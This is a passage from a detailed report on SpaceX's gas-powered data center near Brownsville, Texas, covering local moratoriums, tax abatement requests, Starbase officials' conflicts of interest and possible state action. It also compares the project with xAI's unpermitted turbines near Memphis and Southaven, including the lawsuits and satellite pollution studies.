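Brownsville had no data center moratorium in force when it released the land. It was working on one because an unidentified company had applied in July to convert a former Southwest Key building near the port into a data center. The company withdrew its application after residents objected. In early August the city started work on a 90-day pause, which it expected to finalize by September, according to KRGV's *Brownsville puts data center projects on hold for 90 days*. The pause was still a proposal on 8 October, when the city held its last hearing on it, according to KRGV's *Brownsville advances moratorium on data centers* (2026).

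By November, news coverage was describing SpaceX's project as sidestepping the moratorium, and the project did avoid it. The permanent rules that the city was considering would have been a much bigger obstacle than the 90-day pause. They could limit a data center to five acres, about 1 percent of SpaceX's tract, and require it to be at least a mile from homes, schools and hospitals. They could also require a special permit and closed-loop cooling. Under the size limit alone, SpaceX would have needed an exemption to build this project in Brownsville.

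Activists told the San Antonio Current that the timing was no coincidence, because the vote came three days before a city workshop on the moratorium. SpaceX almost certainly had a power plant in mind by then. Its consultants filed the registration for 35 specific turbines only ten days after the vote, and activists found SpaceX advertising for data center and power plant engineers soon after the meeting. This is good evidence that the company withheld its plans, but weaker evidence about its motive, since SpaceX could have wanted a friendlier permitting office and faster utilities even if Brownsville had never considered a moratorium.

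It is unclear exactly when the tract became part of Starbase. Greenwood reported that the city's November hearing notice placed it within city limits. In August, Starbase was planning September hearings on annexing about 7,133 acres, but reports do not show whether that area included the data center site.

Cameron County probably couldn't pause the project either. Texas counties have no general zoning power, and their authority to adopt moratoriums is disputed. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that after Hood County considered a moratorium, State Senator Paul Bettencourt asked the attorney general to investigate counties that had passed them. Robert Paterson, who studies land use at the University of Texas at Austin, told the newspaper there was no good test case. A county would have an even weaker claim to authority over land inside a city.

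### The two tax requests

SpaceX asked for separate tax breaks because the county and the city each charge their own property tax.

| | Cameron County | Starbase |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 100 percent abatement for ten years, with annual payments in place of some taxes | 100 percent abatement for ten years, with a related development agreement |
| Who decides | Five county commissioners, including the county judge | Three city commissioners |
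| Status on 6 December 2026 | Halted by a 3–2 vote on 17 November | Hearing on 9 December |

After several hours of closed-session discussion, Cameron County commissioners voted 3–2 against giving public notice of a hearing on 29 December, and never reached a vote on the tax break itself (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026, *Cameron County commissioners block tax break request for SpaceX’s $24B data center*). County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr. and Commissioner Joey Lopez voted to go ahead. Lopez wanted to see the full figures before deciding and said the request was now "dead" (Edwards, 2026, *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center*). Coverage of the vote does not give the reasons of the three commissioners who voted no.

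At a county tax rate of about 0.4 percent, the full tax on $13.8 billion would be around $55 million in the first year. That is about $110,000 for each of the 500 permanent jobs that SpaceX expects to create. The annual payments would have reduced the county's net cost, but their size is not public.

SpaceX defended those payments two days after the vote. It argued that computing equipment loses value quickly, so ordinary tax revenue would vary from year to year, while agreed payments would be predictable. The equipment does depreciate quickly, but steadier payments aren't necessarily larger, and the county could get some of the same stability by saving part of the tax revenue from the early years.

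The refusal does not stop SpaceX from building the data center or the power plant. Marigny (2026) explains in *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request* that it also does not affect the state air permit or the request to Starbase. SpaceX has not said it will cancel or move the project, and it remains open to talks with local governments. If it builds without a county agreement, it will owe the usual county tax.

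A later agreement might be worth less to SpaceX. Under Texas law, an abatement generally covers only the value a company adds after the year it signs. An agreement signed in December would start from nearly empty land, but one signed next year could exclude whatever was already there on 1 January. This may be why the county hearing was scheduled for so late in December.

### Who would decide in Starbase

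Starbase's mayor, Bobby Peden, is SpaceX's vice president for test and launch operations in Texas and has worked for the company since 2013. Commissioner Jordan Buss is SpaceX's senior director of environmental, health and safety. The commission's third member, Lois Wallace, runs clinical trials remotely for a pharmaceutical company. The public may speak at the hearing, which starts at 7 p.m.

Texas conflict-of-interest law probably won't stop Peden and Buss from voting. An official who gets more than a tenth of their income from a company normally has to disclose it and abstain from decisions that specially benefit that company. But officials can vote if most of the governing body has a similar conflict and discloses it. Peden and Buss are two of the three commissioners, so both could disclose their jobs and vote, which makes approval seem likely.

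Starbase's decision on a tax abatement matters less to Brownsville residents than the county's did, because people across Cameron County depend on county services, while Starbase's tax revenue supports a small company town. Neither request covers school taxes, because Texas does not let school districts grant this kind of abatement.

### The case for the project

Supporters' economic case rests mainly on construction work and tax revenue. SpaceX's application to the county estimates about 5,550 construction jobs and 500 permanent ones. Giella reported that by late November the company was saying the project had already created more than 3,000 construction jobs. SpaceX also says its investments will bring new money to schools and public services. That is plausible even with both abatements, although in Texas extra local school revenue partly replaces state aid.

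SpaceX would create few permanent jobs relative to its investment, about one for every $48 million. Saronic, a maker of autonomous boats that received a tax deal in Brownsville this year, plans to spend $3.2 billion and create 10,000 jobs, or about $320,000 per job. Job estimates in applications are also not guarantees. The Texas Tribune examined 53 local tax agreements for 34 Texas data centers and found that they guaranteed a total of 465 jobs. About half had no job requirement.

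Some residents supported the land deal because of the water. Louis Balderas, who owns a business that follows activity at Starbase, expected the deal to help with drought and thought many people opposed it because SpaceX was involved. Cowen made a similar argument about future generations. Brownsville also gets the money without competing for grants or taking out loans that its water customers would have to repay.

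However, the water agreement is a benefit of releasing the land and does not depend on whether the data center runs on gas. It also doesn't guarantee SpaceX any water. McCorkle said the company would be "in line like everyone else". SpaceX's operations in the area already used about 2 million gallons a day in August, and cooling the data center could add to that.

### Objections to this plant

Most of the public comments from named residents were made before November, while nobody outside SpaceX could yet be sure what it would build, so they are more about secrecy and consent than about turbines. Bekah Hinojosa of the South Texas Environmental Justice Network told the August meeting that the city was rushing the release at the expense of low-income residents and had not provided enough information. Uriel Gavito, another resident, asked why the public couldn't know how SpaceX would use the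 land.

The evidence strongly supports this complaint. The commissioners first received the annexation plan about 90 minutes after the public comment period closed. Some people kept speaking, and police escorted several of them out. Cowen agreed that the process was rushed and said he wished he had another month or two. The deal did not legally require anyone to disclose the data center, but residents who did not know about the gas plant could not object to it.

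Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has made a similar complaint about the state regulator, TCEQ, restarting data center permits without announcing it. Residents also had no formal chance to comment on the turbines, so officials decided on both the land release and the air permit before the public could respond to the actual plan.

Pollution is the objection most specific to the gas plant, and short peaks in pollution near the site are a bigger concern than average air quality. SpaceX could reduce the pollution with fewer turbines, better exhaust treatment or a different power source, but none of those changes would address the complaint about consent.

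### Objections to data centers and to SpaceX

Opposition to data centers in Brownsville began before anyone connected SpaceX with one. At one commission meeting, 26 people signed up to speak about a rumored data center and to call for a moratorium, according to The Rider, the student newspaper at the local university. They were responding to the unidentified company's July proposal. KRGV's *Data center application withdrawn as Brownsville works on new policy* reported that Hugo Izaguirre, whose family has lived in the area for generations, also opposed that project. These comments show that some residents oppose data centers, but they were not objections to SpaceX's turbines.

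Other people object to SpaceX being on the coast at all. In June, the South Texas Environmental Justice Network joined a lawsuit to stop the US Fish and Wildlife Service from giving the company more than 700 acres of public land. In an interview republished as NationofChange's *‘Land Grab’* (2026), Bekah Hinojosa said that SpaceX had built Starbase on wetlands and in a major wildlife corridor. Matthew Rosas, a Brownsville resident, also cited the environmental effects of SpaceX's existing operations when he criticized the land release.

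Opponents also object to SpaceX's political power. Before Starbase became a city, the community organizer Denisce Palacios said that a company town would give SpaceX more say over the Rio Grande Valley, according to The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX launch site likely to become Texas’ next city after today’s election* (2025). The data center strengthens that argument because Starbase, which in 2025 was a settlement around a rocket factory, now controls zoning for a power plant whose exhaust would mostly reach people who can't vote in the city's elections.

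Objections about tax fairness also predate this project. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that when Saronic sought its tax deal, opponents said it would shift costs from a rich company to residents and take money from schools. The first argument also applies to SpaceX, but the second is weaker because SpaceX's requests don't cover school taxes.

Several of the people with the most influence have said little. Starbase officials declined to comment to Newsweek, which also contacted SpaceX, Peden and Buss about the tax request and reported no reply. SpaceX did not answer the Tribune's questions after the August vote but has since publicly defended its tax proposal.

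### What the next governor could do

The governor-elect pledged during her campaign to stop data center approvals until lawmakers provide "real protections" for Texans. In the coverage so far, she has not promised to cancel SpaceX's permit, and she couldn't do that alone.

Only TCEQ or a court could take away the turbine permit. TCEQ can suspend or revoke an air permit after notice and a hearing, but it needs legal grounds, such as a violation or an application that left out important facts. A governor's opposition to data centers isn't enough. If TCEQ found that SpaceX had started construction illegally, it could have grounds, but it would more likely issue a fine. The agency could also tighten the standard permit for power plants, but existing plants would normally get at least two years to comply.

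The governor-elect will also inherit the three commissioners who run TCEQ. They serve six-year terms that end in different years. As governor, she can choose which of them is chair but can't dismiss her predecessor's appointees, so it would normally take her more than two years to appoint a majority.

She could act faster on permits that TCEQ has not yet issued. Governor Greg Abbott's September pause showed that the agency will stop issuing permits when a governor tells it to. A similar order in January could delay the fuel cells, which make up most of the site's planned generating capacity. If TCEQ approves them before 19 January, the order would come too late. A pause much longer than Abbott's might also face a legal challenge, since state law requires TCEQ to process applications.

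Lasting changes would need the Legislature, which meets on 12 January. Members have already filed several bills, according to Hiar and Webb:

- Senator Judith Zaffirini's bill would prohibit local governments from giving data centers tax abatements.
- A House bill would end data centers' sales tax exemption for the power they use.
- Another House bill would make it harder for counties to sign nondisclosure agreements with data centers.

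Lawmakers from both parties have said they want to end the tax incentives, and Abbott recommended removing the sales tax exemption. Democrats will control the House and the governor's office. The Legislature could also require public notice for registrations under the standard permit, or give counties clear authority to pause construction.

These laws would probably come too late to change much at this site. The regular session runs until the end of May, and most new laws take effect about three months later unless two thirds of each chamber votes for an earlier date. The Texas constitution also restricts laws that undo existing contracts. If Starbase signs a ten-year abatement in December, SpaceX could probably keep it even if the Legislature banned such agreements in 2027.

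## How the case compares with xAI's turbines in Memphis

SpaceX's plan for Texas closely follows what xAI did around Memphis, but its legal position is stronger because Texas issued a permit before any turbine near Brownsville is known to have run. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines for more than a year without an air permit. In nearby Southaven, Mississippi, it has run dozens more without one, and on 30 October a federal judge rejected its argument that they are exempt. Satellites show that nitrogen dioxide near the Southaven turbines has risen by about half. The Texas permit should prevent pollution on that scale, but only if SpaceX's exhaust treatment works.

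SpaceX now calls xAI SpaceXAI, though court papers still use the old name.

### Memphis: more than a year without a permit

xAI leased a former factory in southwest Memphis in March 2024 and turned it into its first Colossus data center. The site is beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood. By 12 June at least 16 turbines were there, according to Pallone (2026), a senior Democrat in Congress, in a letter to Elon Musk. They could generate 105 MW, and Pallone ranked the site as the county's third-largest source of pollution. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organization filed in its later lawsuit over Southaven, alleges that xAI kept adding turbines until March 2025, when it had 35 with a capacity of 421 MW.

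The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, said the turbines were exempt because they were temporary. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the NAACP and several local groups, disagreed. Responding later to the same argument in Mississippi, SELC lawyer Patrick Anderson said turbines need air permits no matter what anyone calls them, according to DeSoto County News.

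In January 2025 xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines that it said would be permanent, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. That April, SELC photographed the site from a hired aircraft with a thermal camera and found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. The images are good evidence that xAI was running far more turbines than it had applied for, but they can't show how much each one emitted. SELC used manufacturers' data to estimate emissions of 1,200 to 2,000 tons of NOx a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*. That is more than the combined emissions of a nearby refinery, a chemical plant, a gas power plant and the Memphis airport.

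The NAACP threatened to sue in June 2025. In July the health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of NOx a year. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and a NOx level of 2 ppm, according to Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*. The turbines are Solar SMT-130s, a model that SpaceX also listed in Texas. At the rating SpaceX gave there, 15 would supply about 247 MW.

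xAI could manage with fewer turbines because it also had grid power. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, approved 150 MW for the site in November 2024, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online timeline of the dispute. With the 15 turbines, that comes to almost 400 MW, nearly as much as the original 35 could generate.

The NAACP and SELC challenged the July permit, and their challenge was still open in March 2026 (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). There appear to be no reports of an outcome or of any penalty for the period without a permit.

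### What the Memphis air studies could detect

Three kinds of air study in Memphis seem to disagree, largely because they measured different things.

The first was a computer model that Chunrong Jia, an environmental health researcher at the University of Memphis, used in March 2025 to calculate how the emissions xAI had reported would spread. PM2.5 would rise by about 1 percent in an area already over the national limit, and nitrogen dioxide would stay well below its limit, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, a reprint of the researchers' account. The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality* pointed out that the result depends on xAI's figures being accurate. If the turbines emitted several times as much as xAI reported, the model would underestimate their pollution by the same factor.

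The city then commissioned air sampling over two days in June 2025. The results matched the model, and the instruments detected no benzene or sulfur dioxide, according to The Mainstream (2025). Two days of sampling could reveal a severe and constant problem, but it could easily miss a plume that the wind carried elsewhere, and it can't establish a yearly average.

Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, analyzed satellite data for TIME. They found that average nitrogen dioxide was 3 percent higher after June 2024 than before, but peak levels around the data center were 79 percent higher. Both figures can be correct, because a narrow plume that moves with the wind barely changes an average but can greatly increase the highest readings close to the source. Peaks are less reliable evidence than averages, because a few unusual days can change them a lot.

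Opponents cite the 79 percent figure, while the Memphis researchers concluded that the turbines had made little difference to air quality. The most likely explanation is that the turbines had a small effect on average pollution across the city and a larger effect for short periods near the site. None of these studies measured the air at Boxtown homes over a full year, so they can't rule out harmful peaks there.

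### Southaven: from three turbines to 69

xAI built its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, about a mile from a power plant site in Southaven. Brent Mayo, its vice president of operations, had told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it did at the first Colossus, according to the NAACP's complaint.

Mayo emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the turbines on 25 July 2025. The agency replied four days later in a letter, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025). It accepted that the turbines were "mobile", because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would leave within 12 months, and concluded that they needed no permit. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August.

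The site had 18 turbines by the end of October and 27 by December. In June 2026 xAI had 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By late July it had 69, with a total capacity of about 1.8 GW, according to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*. Only 14 of them had selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

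Opponents have collected stronger evidence about xAI's turbines than anyone has for Texas. A thermal image from 31 October 2025 shows at least nine of the 18 turbines running. The complaint also lists concrete pads, transformers, gas lines and electrical lines, which the NAACP cites as signs that xAI built a long-term power plant.

### The Mississippi permit and the retirement deadlines

While the temporary turbines ran, xAI sought a permit for a permanent plant on the same land. The state published a draft on 16 January 2026 and held a hearing on 17 February. More than 200 residents came and none spoke in favor, according to a protest letter from the NAACP (2026).

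Mississippi's permit board approved the plant unanimously on 10 March, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI's Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The permit allows 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW, requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and limits NOx to about 423 tons a year. The board met on an election day, nearly three hours from Southaven, and opponents had asked it to move the meeting.

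Critics also said regulators had ignored pollution from the turbines already on the site. The state replied that its review excluded those turbines because they needed no construction permit. Briefly's *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash* includes a statement, apparently from xAI, that the permit went beyond what the law requires and that nobody nearby would breathe unhealthy levels of pollution. That defense applies to the 41 permanent turbines and their SCR but barely addresses the temporary turbines.

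The permanent plant then fell behind schedule, so xAI kept the temporary turbines and added more. On 30 July it agreed with the state to start removing them on 18 August, but some could stay up to five months past their original deadlines (Rozier, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, 2026). The company said it would remove them all by July 2027 as it brought permanent power online (Benzinga, *SpaceXAI Agrees To Pull Temporary Turbines Near Memphis*, 2026). Environmental groups objected that the deal allowed another year of illegal pollution (Memphis Flyer, *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*).

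The deal does not cap the site's total emissions. Under its terms, permission for all 14 turbines with SCR expires at the end of 2026, but most of those without SCR can stay until dates between March and July 2027. Qiang and colleagues calculated that the fleet's average NOx emissions per unit of capacity would therefore rise by about 16 percent in January 2027.

### The lawsuit over Southaven

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, require better pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). No ruling on that request has been reported.

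In June xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the turbines were mobile, that the state had told it they were exempt, and that the NAACP had no right to sue. The US Justice Department also asked for dismissal, citing the military's use of xAI's Grok model. A Defense Department official wrote that losing the data center's power would hurt the armed forces, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the EPA joined the government's request in July, six months after restating its policy that such turbines need permits.

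On 19 October the court ruled against both, holding that the government can't end a citizens' lawsuit on its own authority, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government has that power, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

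On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the lawsuit. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), she accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but said the court didn't have to follow it. She found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality rules. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the decision lets the case proceed but does not find that xAI broke the law. Still, the decision rejects xAI's main reason for not having a permit. Relying on the state's letter might now help the company more in reducing a penalty than in avoiding one.

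### What satellites found at Southaven

The evidence from Southaven is much stronger than that from Memphis, partly because the Southaven plant is much larger. Two research teams used TEMPO, a satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every daylight hour.

Qiang and colleagues compared the air within 5 km of the turbines with the air in similar areas 10 to 20 km away, then compared April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years. Nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about 49 percent. Data from a second satellite also showed a sharp rise, and none of the 655 other US urban locations in the study had such an unusual increase. The rise grew as xAI added turbines and extended downwind, so traffic or weather is unlikely to explain it. Two nearby TVA power plants emitted far too little to cause it.

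About 116,000 people live where the increase was clearest, two thirds of them in Tennessee. Of the 116,000, about 76 percent are Black and 27 percent live in poverty. The nearest recently active official nitrogen dioxide monitor is about 25 km away, outside the affected area. The satellites measure the total nitrogen dioxide in the lower atmosphere, so these results don't establish whether the air people breathe exceeded a federal limit.

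In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimated emissions from the Southaven plant. They combined two weeks of satellite images at a time, rotating each so that the wind pointed the same way and the faint plumes lined up. They then measured how much nitrogen dioxide the wind was carrying away from the plant. When they tested the method on seven power plants with known emissions, its results were too low by a factor of about 1.8, so they scaled up the Southaven figure accordingly.

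The estimates for Southaven differ widely. The table converts each one to tons a year, as if the same rate lasted all year.

| Basis | NOx, tons a year |
|---|---|
| Permit limit for the 41 permanent turbines | 423 |
| Qiang and colleagues: turbine models and running time, April to July | About 2,100 |
| Qiang and colleagues: gas deliveries, mid-July to September | About 1,700–3,000 |
| Earthjustice: the most the turbines could emit | More than 5,000 |
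| Gauld and colleagues: satellite images after February | About 8,400, give or take 1,600 |

The lower estimates are probably closer to the truth. For turbines without SCR, Gauld and colleagues' result implies about 55 ppm of NOx in the exhaust, even if every turbine ran at full output. Qiang and colleagues' figure implies about 27 ppm, much closer to test results for similar turbines elsewhere. The satellite estimate is also higher than the maximum that the plaintiffs' own lawyers give. Unlike the satellite estimate, however, the lower estimates assume that the burners and water injection work properly. By any of these estimates, the temporary turbines emit at least four times what the permanent plant's permit allows.

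Qiang and colleagues estimate that fine particles formed from this NOx cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, more than 80 percent of them outside Mississippi. The figure nearly doubles with a newer formula linking particles to death rates. The estimate leaves out ozone, asthma and particles emitted directly from the stacks. The turbines without SCR produced 78 percent of the electricity but 98 percent of the NOx. Adding SCR to them would prevent nearly nine in ten of those deaths.

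SCR doesn't remove every health cost. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) commissioned a study of the permanent plant, announced in *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). The study put the damage at $30 million to $44 million a year, according to Live in the Future. Qiang and colleagues' figure for the temporary turbines is only slightly higher, at $49 million, although those turbines emit about five times as much NOx. The SELC study must therefore include other kinds of harm or use a higher cost per ton.

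### The three sites side by side

| | Memphis | Southaven | Near Brownsville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines | 35 at the peak, 421 MW | 69 in July 2026, about 1.8 GW | 35, 748 MW |
| Later equipment | 15 permitted turbines, about 247 MW | 41 turbines, 1.2 GW | Eight turbines, 708 MW; 4.3 GW of fuel cells under review |
| Permit before installing temporary turbines | No | No | Apparently not for the first ones |
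| Permit before running them | No | No | Yes, as far as is known |
| NOx controls | SCR on the 15 permitted turbines | SCR on 14 of the 69; required on the 41 | SCR likely |
| Annual NOx limit | 87 tons for the 15 | None for the 69; 423 tons for the 41 | 248.86 tons |
| Grid connection | Yes, 150 MW approved in 2024 | On-site plant is the primary source | None |
| People nearby | Boxtown, next to the site | 116,000 where nitrogen dioxide rose most | Los Fresnos (8,000), 10 miles downwind; parts of Brownsville are closer |
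| Public hearing on the air permit | April 2025, after turbines were running | February 2026, on the permanent plant only | None |
| Status on 6 December 2026 | Permitted; outcome of challenge unknown | Lawsuit continuing; temporary turbines due out by July 2027 | Turbines permitted, installation begun |

### What SpaceX is repeating in Texas

The equipment in the two cases is much the same. The Southaven fleet included SMT-130 and TM2500 turbines, and those two models make up 26 of the 35 temporary turbines in Texas. Trinity Consultants dealt with regulators on both projects. The count of 35 turbines in both Memphis and Texas is probably a coincidence, since the Texas set is nearly twice as powerful.

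SpaceX could move turbines from Southaven to the site near Brownsville. It has to remove 69 from Southaven by next July and needs 35 near Brownsville, and Qiang and colleagues warn that mobile turbines can move from one temporary site to the next for decades. There is no public evidence that SpaceX plans to do this. If it did, most of the Southaven turbines have no SCR, so they could run only part of the year under the Texas cap.

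SpaceX also appears to be making the same legal argument, that temporary turbines don't need a permit for their first year. The October ruling makes this harder to defend. Judge Brown was interpreting Mississippi's rules, and her decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. But Mississippi and Texas share a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit. If xAI appeals and loses, federal courts in Texas would have to follow that court's reading of federal law, including on the right of citizens to sue, which opponents of the Texas plant may need.

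Another risk is that temporary turbines stay longer than planned. At Southaven, each turbine was supposed to be removed within 12 months, but the fleet will have been there for nearly two years by the final deadline. SpaceX has given no removal date for its Texas turbines.

### What is different in Texas

SpaceX went to the state much earlier this time. It registered the Texas turbines in September and had a permit 69 days later. Even if it installed some of them too soon, that would be a smaller violation than running dozens for a year, as xAI did in Memphis, and installing them would not have exposed anyone to exhaust.

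The Texas permit also limits the temporary turbines. Its NOx cap works out to about 333 tons a year per gigawatt, slightly stricter than the 350 or so in the Memphis permit and the permit for Southaven's permanent plant. By contrast, the NAACP's estimate for the first 27 Southaven turbines comes to more than 3,400 tons per gigawatt. Unlike the Texas permit, the Memphis and Southaven permits explicitly require SCR. The Southaven permit also requires continuous NOx monitoring, but it isn't clear whether the Texas permit does.

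SpaceX has followed the permit process more closely in Texas, but residents there have had less say. People in Memphis and Southaven could speak at hearings on the air permits, although the turbines were already running. Residents around Brownsville had no hearing because SpaceX used a standard permit.

The Texas site depends more on its turbines than the Memphis site does because it has no grid connection. In Memphis, grid power let xAI replace 35 turbines with 15. In Texas, if the permanent turbines or fuel cells arrive late, SpaceX will have to keep the temporary turbines running or leave computers idle. The fuel cells could eventually make local air pollution per megawatt-hour much lower than at either of the other sites, but so far SpaceX has only applied for them.

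The Texas site has a better setting in one respect, because the nearest town directly downwind is about 10 miles away, though some Brownsville neighborhoods are closer. The Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. The increase in nitrogen dioxide fell by half within about 2.4 miles of the turbines. Residents have also filed a proposed class action over the noise, and one NAACP member who lives less than a mile away wears earplugs at night, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

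The settings are similar in other ways. Brownsville's poverty rate of 24 percent is close to that of the affected area around Southaven, and both places already had polluted air, with too much ozone around Memphis and too many fine particles in Cameron County. Many of the people downwind also live outside the jurisdiction in charge of the site. Near Southaven, they live in Tennessee rather than Mississippi, and near Starbase, they live in other towns.

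### Whether satellites could check the Texas plant

Satellites could probably reveal a serious failure to control NOx in Texas, but they couldn't confirm that SpaceX was meeting its cap. Qiang and colleagues estimate that satellites could detect a source at Southaven only if it emitted at a rate of at least about 970 tons a year. That is nearly four times the Texas cap, so satellites wouldn't detect a plant that complied.

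If SpaceX ran the turbines at full output with the same NOx emission rate as the Southaven units without SCR, they would release about 3,300 tons a year, well above the detection threshold. With good low-NOx burners but no SCR, they would release about 1,100 tons, which would be hard to distinguish from the background. The threshold may also be higher near Brownsville because of the steady Gulf wind. At Southaven, about three quarters of the increase came during light wind, when pollution built up around the plant.

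Emissions two or three times the permitted level would therefore probably not appear in satellite data. Regulators would need continuous monitors in the stacks to catch such a violation, and residents would need access to the readings.
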